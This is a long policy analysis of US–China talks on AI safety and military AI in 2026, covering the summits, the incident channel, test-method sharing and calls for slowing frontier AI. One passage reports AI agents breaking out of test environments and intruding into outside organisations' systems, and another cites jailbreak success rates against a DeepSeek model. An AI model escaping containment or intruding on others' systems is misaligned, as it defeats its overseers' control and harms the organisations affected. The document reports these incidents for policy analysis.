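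Hendrycks and colleagues also weaken their own objection by proposing tools that a treaty could use, though they intend them partly for chip denial and partly for their standoff. Chips would measure signal delays from several landmarks to establish their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify most countries but not a building. Tamper-evident cameras would confirm that declared chips stay where they are. Inspectors might use AI systems that examine a rival's code and report only whether it complies. The claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres is too optimistic, since other researchers expect satellites to miss the smaller ones. Engineers could settle much of this with trials, which the two governments could begin before agreeing on any limit. Trials would show much less about whether an army was keeping a promise on how it used its models.

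The remaining argument for delay is that the stronger side will get better terms later. Its appeal depends on the American lead growing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how that could happen if AI systems take over AI research. If this made research ten times faster, a country that started six months before its rival would make five years of ordinary progress before the rival began. The United States would then have little reason to accept limits today.

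But the same authors reject a race for monopoly, which the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, had encouraged by recommending a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that China would notice such a project and would not wait for its results. Delaying talks could also make the export control problem worse, because the further behind China falls, the more it will want relief from the controls.

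At a Harvard forum that Allison moderated in October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead in AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Other estimates from 2026 were only two or three months. If the lead remains this short, the United States will gain little bargaining power by waiting. Nobody can tell from measurements of past models whether a short lead could suddenly become decisive, and a government that waited to find out might already have lost the chance to negotiate.

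## The Beijing summit and new calls, January to August 2026

When 2026 began, American and Chinese officials had not met to discuss AI for nineteen months. In January Jake Sullivan, who no longer held office, publicly urged them to resume talks. In February both governments declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. China had also refused the text at the previous conference, held in Seoul in 2024. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) counted 35 signatories to the Spanish declaration and noted that none had the computing power or data to cause a global catastrophe. In May Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI.

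### What brought AI back to the agenda

The most likely cause is Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It could also combine flaws into a working attack without expert help. It found nearly 300 flaws in Firefox, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20.

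Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese models would match these abilities in six to twelve months, leaving that long to repair the flaws. Washington therefore had a reason to care about models it did not control. Beijing presumably did too, since an American company already had a tool that could attack Chinese computers.

Tech Times calls Mythos the immediate catalyst for putting AI safety on the summit agenda, and reports that senior White House officials raised models like it with journalists. This is better evidence of influence on the summit than there is for Kissinger and Allison's essay having influenced the Woodside agreement. The 1963 hotline also came about because of a frightening event, after years of proposals had failed to produce a hotline.

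Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three American policy researchers, travelled to China as private citizens about two weeks before the summit to argue that losing control of AI was one of the most consequential risks of the time, as they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). There is no evidence that their trip affected the summit's agenda.

### What the two governments said in Beijing

AI was a late and modest item on the summit agenda. On 6 May, eight days before the summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were still considering whether to include it. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* describes the plan as regular meetings on unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. China had involved a vice finance minister,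 Liao Min, but had not yet formally named a counterpart to Bessent, according to The Standard's *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*.

The US–Iran war also competed for attention. It had already forced the two governments to reschedule the summit once, and Chinese officials were uneasy about meeting before it ended, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Xi Summit Stays on Track Despite China's Iran Concerns* (2026) reported. Before the summit, a White House official said the administration wanted to "open up a conversation" about AI but had not decided how formal any channel would be.

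Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May. On the flight home Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which guardrails he meant, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". MacCarthy and Schonander quote Bessent as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the models. Bessent did not mention autonomous weapons, which had been on the list a week earlier.

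The Chinese government said less about AI at first. Free Press Journal's summary of China's readout, in *Trump-Xi Summit Focused On 'Strategic Stability' Despite Limited Major Breakthroughs* (2026), covers nearly nine hours of meetings and planned exchanges on trade, military dialogue, farming, tourism and public health, but does not mention AI. On 19 May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI. Quartz (2026) reported that by 21 July officials were planning a first round for September and that Beijing had made no further public comment.

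The two presidents seem to have talked about the race at least as much as the risks. In *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi* (Guldogan, 2026), Trump recalls Xi saying that "it was the two of us" fighting for AI while other countries lagged behind. This is only Trump's account, but it matches the premise of Kissinger and Allison's case for two-country talks. They, however, saw a contest between two countries as a reason for restraint.

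Bessent told CNBC that the United States could pursue AI talks with China "because we are in the lead". Kissinger had argued that neither side could gain a lasting advantage, and others had argued that China would negotiate seriously only as an equal. Bessent's reasoning suits a government that wants to lose nothing by talking, but it gives Beijing little reason to accept limits and would no longer apply if China caught up.

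Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, expected little, though he had worked on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure. After the summit, he told reporters that China's "number-one priority" was catching up with the United States.

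Dodge and Hochberg, in their National Institute for Public Policy paper, fear nearly the opposite. They think Beijing strongly favours AI arms control, because American companies would obey a treaty while the Communist Party let Chinese ones ignore it. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. McGuire's account fits the Geneva meeting better, because the Chinese delegation spent its effort there on export controls instead of pursuing the limits that Dodge and Hochberg think would benefit Beijing.

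### Sharing the method of a test but not the result

The year's main proposal in Foreign Affairs, which had published the 2023 essay, was *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), published on 7 April. Christina Knight and Scott Singer name three dangers: someone could use AI to engineer a pathogen, launch autonomous cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, or spread deepfakes that destroy public trust. In each case, an individual misusing a model could harm either country, wherever that person lived.

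Knight and Singer want the two governments to agree on how to look for dangers, while each keeps its findings to itself. They do not propose limits on what either country may build, and they say reducing the risks does not require slower innovation. They start with red teams, groups that attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses. The two sides could discuss how to design such experiments and run them on a larger scale, but not the prompts that succeed.

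Their second subject is laboratory studies that use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. Researchers with different levels of training attempt a task with AI's help, and the organisers measure whether they do better than people who rely on published literature. Governments could compare security rules for these studies without explaining how experts get useful answers from the model. They could also discuss filters and usage restrictions that sit outside the model, and avoid safeguards that require access to its inner workings.

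This partly solves the problem that a test for a danger can also show people how to create it. Singer, in a Carnegie Endowment commentary written for the summit, adds that the US government should work closely with AI developers so that officials do not give away company or security secrets. But method and content are hard to separate. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, quoted in *MAD problem*, says it is difficult to distinguish data for monitoring safety from information that helps developers build better AI.

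Withholding results also means that neither side learns whether the other has run the tests, so the proposal would produce common practice without verification. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan defends a similar approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would act on its own. Karson Elmgren, one of the researchers who had travelled to China, suggests that they might still reach similar positions, because officials who read the same technical papers may reach reasonable conclusions separately.

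Knight and Singer cite the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind, and set up a national ethics committee. The case shows that Beijing can adopt international norms without a treaty. However, edited embryos promised no military or commercial advantage worth defending, so the case is weak evidence of what China would do with a technology it considers decisive.

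Parallel work also requires both sides to be able to do it. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which one DeepSeek model obeyed malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. It also gave harmful responses to 94 percent of standard attempts to bypass its controls, against 8 percent for the American models. They also report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official, thinks Chinese concern about AI safety is performative, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. The Shanghai lab's publication of these results is some evidence against his view, but it doesn't show what the government will do with them.

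### A notification rule and an inspectorate

Knight and Singer mostly leave out the danger that one country's military AI could start a fight by accident. CNAS (2026) argued in May that the talks should cover conventional weapons so that the two powers could tell accidents with AI-enabled weapons from intended uses. It asked what should happen when an AI system attacks the wrong target in cyberspace, and raised the case of an autonomous drone ship. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is the natural model for the drone ship case.

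Under a rule on this pattern, each navy could announce exercises with autonomous vessels in advance, as the 1972 text called for several days' warning of dangerous activities on the high seas. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes revisiting notification arrangements for such exercises. The owner of an uncrewed vessel would have to program it to keep its distance during an encounter and avoid movements that look like an attack. If the vessel then did something its owner had not ordered, the owner would quickly warn the other government, say how it had stopped the vessel, and answer questions at a yearly review.

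A dishonest navy could describe a deliberate probe as a malfunction. The other side could not inspect the software, but it could see whether the behaviour stopped. A navy that reported the same accident every month would soon lose credibility. Lamberth and Scharre thought the rule was a good place to start because it requires each side to judge the other only on conduct it can observe.

It would work less well in cyberspace. At sea, both crews usually know that an incident has happened and whose ship was involved. A government whose AI agent strays into a foreign power grid may be the only one that knows, so sending a warning would mean admitting the intrusion and might reveal the flaw that let the agent in. Yet Tsinghua CISS says other governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation, so a warning would be most valuable in cyberspace. A government would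 probably send one only if it expected the victim to find out anyway.

Before the summit, a Chinese and an American scholar both called for ways to communicate about AI incidents. The first, a Tsinghua scholar whose views AI Safety in China collected, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" but wanted mechanisms for this communication because a malfunction could look like an attack. The second, Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted official channels and limited sharing of information about incidents. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

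The other familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* considers both inspections and a system in which data centres report their activity to an international umpire like the IAEA, and finds both a long way off. The agency's method depends on inspectors weighing a material that every nuclear weapon needs. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but the same chip can train both permitted and forbidden AI models, so counting chips would not be enough for most agreements.

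| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would need to see | What else they might learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips in use | Chips and sales records at declared sites | The country's total computing capacity |
| Size of training runs | Power use and records of what the chips computed | Companies' methods and schedules |
| Release of models that fail a safety test | The model, the test and the result | How capable the model is, and how to draw dangerous help from it |
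| Use of AI in weapons | Software inside military systems | Military secrets |

Agreements further down the table require rivals to reveal more, which is probably why most 2026 proposals go no further than methods of testing.

The IAEA model has a second weakness as a guide for Washington and Beijing. The Nonproliferation Treaty requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors to civilian sites they choose. An AI agency built the same way could inspect other countries while the United States and China largely exempted themselves. If the aim is to restrain those two, US and Soviet inspections of each other's missile sites from the late 1980s are a better precedent.

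### Anticipatory arms control

The nonproliferation specialists who met in California in April 2026 took AI companies as their starting point. Their host, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, used the meeting to launch a continuing effort called the Asilomar Process, after the venue. In July, Shaw and colleagues made the case for it in Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's journal, under the name "anticipatory arms control".

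In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that companies are likely to notice a new capability first, but that specialists in weapons and conflict are better placed to judge whether it creates a real danger. They therefore think the two groups need a standing forum to decide which capabilities need scrutiny or limits. Several companies had already restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, but Herzog and colleagues think the industry often stops short of restrictions that would hurt sales.

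The seven principles are more demanding on nuclear weapons than the Lima pledge. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that AI must not initiate or authorise nuclear use, and that civilian and military authorities must be able to audit any AI that supports a nuclear decision. It also calls on governments to deploy new surveillance and command systems only after showing that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. These requirements would cover the warning and advice that the presidents left out in 2024. The paper also calls on developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release.

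The principles are not binding. The conference secretariat adopted them after listening to the participants, who did not sign them on behalf of their employers. They also do not mention the United States or China. The initiative improves on the timing argument by identifying who could give an early warning, but governments would still have to decide how to respond, and the principles include no method for two rivals to agree on a response.

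Another gathering that July, at Castel Gandolfo near Rome, drew the nuclear comparison more directly. More than 200 people took part, including 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations and 20 people from the AI field, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) describes the AI race as "equally dangerous" to the nuclear one. Because it appeals to all governments, it is more a statement of the values that two-country talks might serve than a proposal for such talks.

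### The letter from inside the companies

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day. The letter, reprinted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It also says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

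The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one count on the first evening, which used LinkedIn figures for staff numbers, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Many employees may not have heard of the letter yet, and senior people signed in larger proportions.

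The letter does not call for an immediate slowdown. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later. This extends the timing argument of Kissinger and Allison, who wanted rivals to agree on restraint before the technology matured. The signatories wanted the means of slowing down to be designed before anyone had agreed to use them.

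That version avoids one of the main problems with early arms control, that governments do not yet know what to limit. Engineers can work on ways to measure computing use or confirm that a training run has stopped before anyone decides when a run should stop. The political problem remains unsolved. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and said that better security and oversight would not contain machines able to improve themselves.

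The text does not name China. Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's strategic futures work, thought that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with". Nolan reports that some experts suggested a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual constraint. But the companies in the press reports are all American, so the Chinese side of any such deal was missing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no laboratory can risk slowing down alone, and the same reasoning applies to the two countries.

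### Whether it was still early

That summer, AI agents that companies were testing broke out of their test environments and entered outside organisations' computer systems. Advocates used the incidents mainly to argue for urgency. The Center for American Progress wrote that they made the timing of the September talks critical, and wanted the two sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. Mowshowitz made a similar argument for the letter.

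The incidents helped the case for talks. Chinese officials in Geneva had treated runaway AI as an academic worry, and the Americans could now point to real events. The incidents also exposed a weakness in relying on the developer's government to send warnings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained one intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests, so a warning from the US government would have come late.

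They also make it harder to describe 2026 as "before capabilities mature". In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes that AI has arrived "not as a future concern, but as a present reality". He says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. CNAS notes that US forces used AI in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. If the deadline was the moment when militaries began to rely on AI, as Kissinger and Allison suggested, Washington and Beijing have missed it.

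Other deadlines had not passed. Neither country is known to have given a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, and to prevent this Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems that stop AI from taking escalatory steps. "Pacing the Frontier" described automated AI research as close but not yet achieved. The deadline for cyberattacks had partly passed, since one American company had a model with dangerous abilities and Amodei expected Chinese models to match it between late 2026 and spring 2027. The first round of talks would take about four months of that interval.

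Because the capability for cyberattack already existed, talks could now only come before it spread. Both governments were already considering ways to slow its spread on their own. According to Quartz, Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to their most capable ones. Each probably had competitive motives as well, but together the two policies would do some of what a non-proliferation agreement would.

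The US government had also become more able to keep a promise to restrain American AI companies. In 2024 Allison had doubted that any president could restrain them without a catastrophe first. By July 2026, Nolan reports, the Trump administration had used export controls to keep Anthropic's newest models off the market for several weeks and had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The rules were improvised and opaque, but a president who can hold back American models can offer Xi limits on them in return for Chinese restraint.

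Trump may not have wanted to offer it. That July he told reporters that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, a commentary on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, criticised the remark in August. A president who believes this will see a slowdown as a loss, even if there are tools to verify it. The letter's narrower request was for help in building those tools, which he could give without changing his mind.

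## The Super Intelligence Dialogue, September to December 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials held the first session in September, during trade talks in New York. By the end of that week the presidents had announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for the governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. The two governments left that agreement out of the written statements they released after the meeting.

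### From the New York talks to the White House summit

Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York on 20 September. According to War on the Rocks, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China Daily's account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade. Only its last sentence mentions that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

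Eight days later, China's Ministry of Commerce explained that Bessent and He had set up an AI dialogue under the trade consultations they lead, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They had already held its first session, on the technology's risks and benefits. Press reports that describe the November round as the first, such as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, therefore date the start of the dialogue two months late.

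The trade setting removes one weakness of the Geneva talks of 2024. Nothing had obliged the Geneva delegations to meet again, but He and Bessent had to keep meeting to manage tariffs and prepare for four presidential meetings expected in 2026. The Geneva channel also lacked an agency that understood frontier models, and Bessent, a finance minister, and He, a vice premier responsible for trade, do not supply that knowledge themselves. Chinese officials in Geneva had to change the subject to complain about chip controls, which come up naturally in a trade negotiation.

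Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September, before the formal talks, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be high on the agenda and that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", which he called "China's position also". Xi said in his opening remarks that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI and keep it under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). He did not ask for any limits in those remarks, so the two positions are compatible, though only Xi claimed a duty to manage the technology.

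The White House published its list of results late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet that Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The lines on AI match almost word for word. Both governments established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their officials had almost certainly negotiated a common text, whereas after Geneva the two governments had published readouts with different subjects, aims and complaints.

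The two governments still differed on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and Beijing promised "in November". They also differed on the name of the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence", or SI, and Beijing calls AI.

### The disagreement over the name

According to the American fact sheet, the two leaders "agreed to use the term" super intelligence in place of artificial intelligence. The Chinese list does not include this agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump has argued that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake" and has said that all US documents will use the new term. When reporters asked about the agreement on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that China attached importance to the American position and respected its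 wording, and that countries could continue to discuss the matter and look for consensus. His answer suggests that Beijing had not agreed to the change, and 24 Chasa's *Пекин коментира американските изявления относно бъдещето на изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report of the briefing, gives no sign that it would adopt the term.

The name could cause trouble if officials took it literally. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability, so by their definition no SI incident has ever occurred. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", which makes clear that the channel covers existing systems.

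Beijing gave up a little more on the form of the talks than on their name. For years it has wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked whether the new mechanism was closer to the American approach, which the reporter described as limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated the position on the United Nations but said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes him calling the dialogue "an important pathway towards AI for good and for all". *AI合作机制偏美方思路*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, notes that Reuters and The New York Times had also judged the arrangement closer to the American model, because it starts with the narrow subject of incident warnings.

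In 2024 China included its call for a United Nations role in AI governance in its account of the Geneva talks. In 2026 it left the call out of the text it shared with Washington and made it at a press briefing instead. Beijing gave up little by doing this, since it was also building an alternative, having recently founded the international AI cooperation organisation that Premier Li Qiang had called for in 2025.

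### A channel without published rules

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote the day after the summit that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. This main gap remained on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

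Reports differ on how far along the channel is. etnet's *中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026), a Hong Kong summary of a speech Bessent gave on 10 November, reports that the mechanism already exists and the two sides can contact each other directly. In the Reuters report of the same speech, carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent describes only an agreement to establish the channel. The second version fits the other evidence better. On 18 November, Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, mentioned a risk analyst who saw room for an AI security hotline, which suggests that none was working yet. None of these reports describes a message that either government has sent.

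The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 were easier to start because existing treaties specified which events required a message. No treaty does this for AI, so the US and Chinese governments would have to write their own list, which may be harder than setting up the communication line.

Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber or biological weapons capabilities reaching non-state groups, as possible subjects for later talks. A government can report an agent that breaks out of a test, because the escape happens at a particular time and the agent has an owner. When a dangerous capability spreads over several months as people download and modify a model, officials have no obvious moment to send a warning, so regular meetings would suit that danger better than an alert line.

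Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But if criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not regard the incident as its own, and might learn about it from the news. The proposal works best for models that a company still runs on its own computers.

### Bessent's offer on testing

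Bessent gave his speech in New York to the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit group. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. The purpose, he said, was to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between two systems. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

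Bessent's stated aims for the talks had expanded since the spring. In May he wanted best practices that would keep AI models away from non-state actors, and in September he focused on incident warnings. His November version was close to a proposal that Christina Knight and Scott Singer had made in Foreign Affairs in April, that the two governments share their safety-testing methods but not the results. It is not known whether his officials drew on that article, and a government that opposed new limits had few other offers it could make.

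Beijing had reason to accept the offer, because China's 2025 action plan had supported platforms on which countries recognise one another's safety assessments, and comparing methods is a first step towards that. But Bessent was describing what Washington expected. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event, and etnet reports only that he called the two countries' joint efforts to improve AI governance indispensable.

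Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). This would be more demanding than Bessent's exchange, which would let each country keep whatever rules it has. A shared list of duties would put pressure on both to require the same tests, although each could still enforce the rules on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors. This would stop short of arms control, but it would be the first part of the dialogue that could delay a product.

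### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

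Two months after the dialogue began, Washington had tightened its export controls, and Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could license. China had not won the relief from controls that its critics feared it would gain through AI talks. It had not left the talks either, although Xi had come to Washington in September wanting looser chip restrictions.

On 20 November, back from China, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had made an agreement on military AI, and called it very important. He described it in three ways during the interview:

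- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- The technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These commitments differ in scope. The first would cover a drone that chooses its own target, and even the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. The other two would cover only large operations, and an army could accept them without changing much, since neither government is known to want a machine to start a war. All three require less than the human control over nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, because a person who watches a screen while software selects the targets is involved but may not be in control.

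The Chinese foreign ministry's account supports Bessent only in part. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The ministry also said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific safety mechanism. EconoTimes' summary refers to human control of AI in general and does not mention armed forces.

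*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published by the US government broadcaster VOA, confirms that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. The omission casts more doubt on the agreement than it would in a less guarded relationship, because Washington and Beijing have usually put their agreements on AI in writing. They published the same sentence in Lima after more than a year of negotiation, and matching lines on the dialogue in September. Before the 2023 Woodside summit, a newspaper also reported a pledge on autonomous weapons that never appeared in either government's readout.

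Bessent was close to the talks and had little reason to invent an agreement. The presidents may well have told each other that humans should make military decisions, and Bessent may have made a general exchange sound more definite than it was. Beijing may also have accepted the idea in private but not wanted to publish a rule for its armed forces that it had not negotiated in detail. Either way, there is only one side's oral account of a principle, and a Chinese officer would have no text to follow.

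Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. If governments do not define which decisions humans must make, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He added that concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking, and said that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". Military experts from both countries could begin developing such scenarios without revealing their software. Liao nonetheless expects deadly mistakes to continue until a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider.

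In Shenzhen, however, Trump himself said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

Bessent answered that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The distinction is reasonable up to a point, since a government can tell its own armed forces to keep a person in the loop without restricting its companies, and Trump was objecting to international rules for the technology as a whole. But it also shows the dialogue's narrow scope. The talks can cover warnings, testing methods and the conduct of armies, while a limit on frontier models would fall under what Trump rejected.

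The accounts of the autumn compare as follows.

| Step | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 20 September | A dialogue to notify each other of AI incidents, and more transparency | Talks on "AI-related issues", which Beijing later called the first session of the dialogue |
| Washington, 24–25 September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel in nearly the same words. Beijing's readout of the leaders' meeting adds that AI must stay under human control |
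| Bessent's speech, 10 November | An exchange of testing methods, and human judgment in command | Joint efforts on AI governance are indispensable |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans involved in military decisions, in Bessent's account only | Coordination on security risks and human control of AI, with no specific mechanism |

### The November round and the Miami summit

Officials planned a separate round of talks for November, though the Korea Times had thought in September that the exchange due by then probably meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese newspaper group, reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November. It said that preparations were under way within the trade consultations, and that the teams had met several times, in person and online, to settle the agenda, participants and subjects. On 24 November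 Caixin still described the round as due that month. None of these accounts confirms that the officials met on the 27th or describes what they discussed.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 in mid-December, at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami. Reuters lists trade as their business there, but not AI. They have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce, which was due to expire on 10 November until they extended it by two months in September.

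The same two men run the trade truce and the AI dialogue. If the truce lapses in January and the trade teams stop meeting, the dialogue will have no one to convene it. The earlier Geneva channel ended with a change of government, but a dispute over tariffs could be enough to end this one.

### Confidence-building and the calls for more

The political scientist Erica Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks on 6 November that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control. They would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of power between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, by whether they make accidental or inadvertent conflict less likely.

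Lonergan argues that arms control has poor prospects because of both great-power politics and the nature of AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and nuclear competition now involves three powers instead of two. AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, so cheating is hard to detect and governments do not want to disclose their capabilities. It also changes quickly, and nobody knows how much military advantage it will bring, so great powers hesitate to accept any constraint.

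Kissinger and Allison wanted talks early because the technology moves so fast, but Lonergan expects the same speed and uncertainty to make governments refuse limits. Both can be right if early talks produce communication and any limits come later.

Lonergan does not think confidence-building is reliable either. A country can easily abandon a voluntary measure, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiating such measures can also become an end in itself. She still sees a benefit when a rival breaks its word, because a departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning.

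One of her examples is especially relevant to an AI channel. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the role of their risk reduction centres to crises involving information technology, and on 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about cyber-enabled interference in the American election. That message accused Russia of deliberate conduct, whereas the crisis lines of the 1960s existed mostly to explain events that might be misread. An AI channel could also be used for accusations. Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and an official who believes that will be tempted to use the line to complain. It is still better to send complaints than to withhold them, but a government that receives mostly accusations may stop volunteering information about its own accidents.

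An agreement between the two presidents on human involvement in military decisions would not change Lonergan's classification. Like the Lima pledge, it would be unwritten and impossible to verify, which makes it closer to confidence-building than to arms control.

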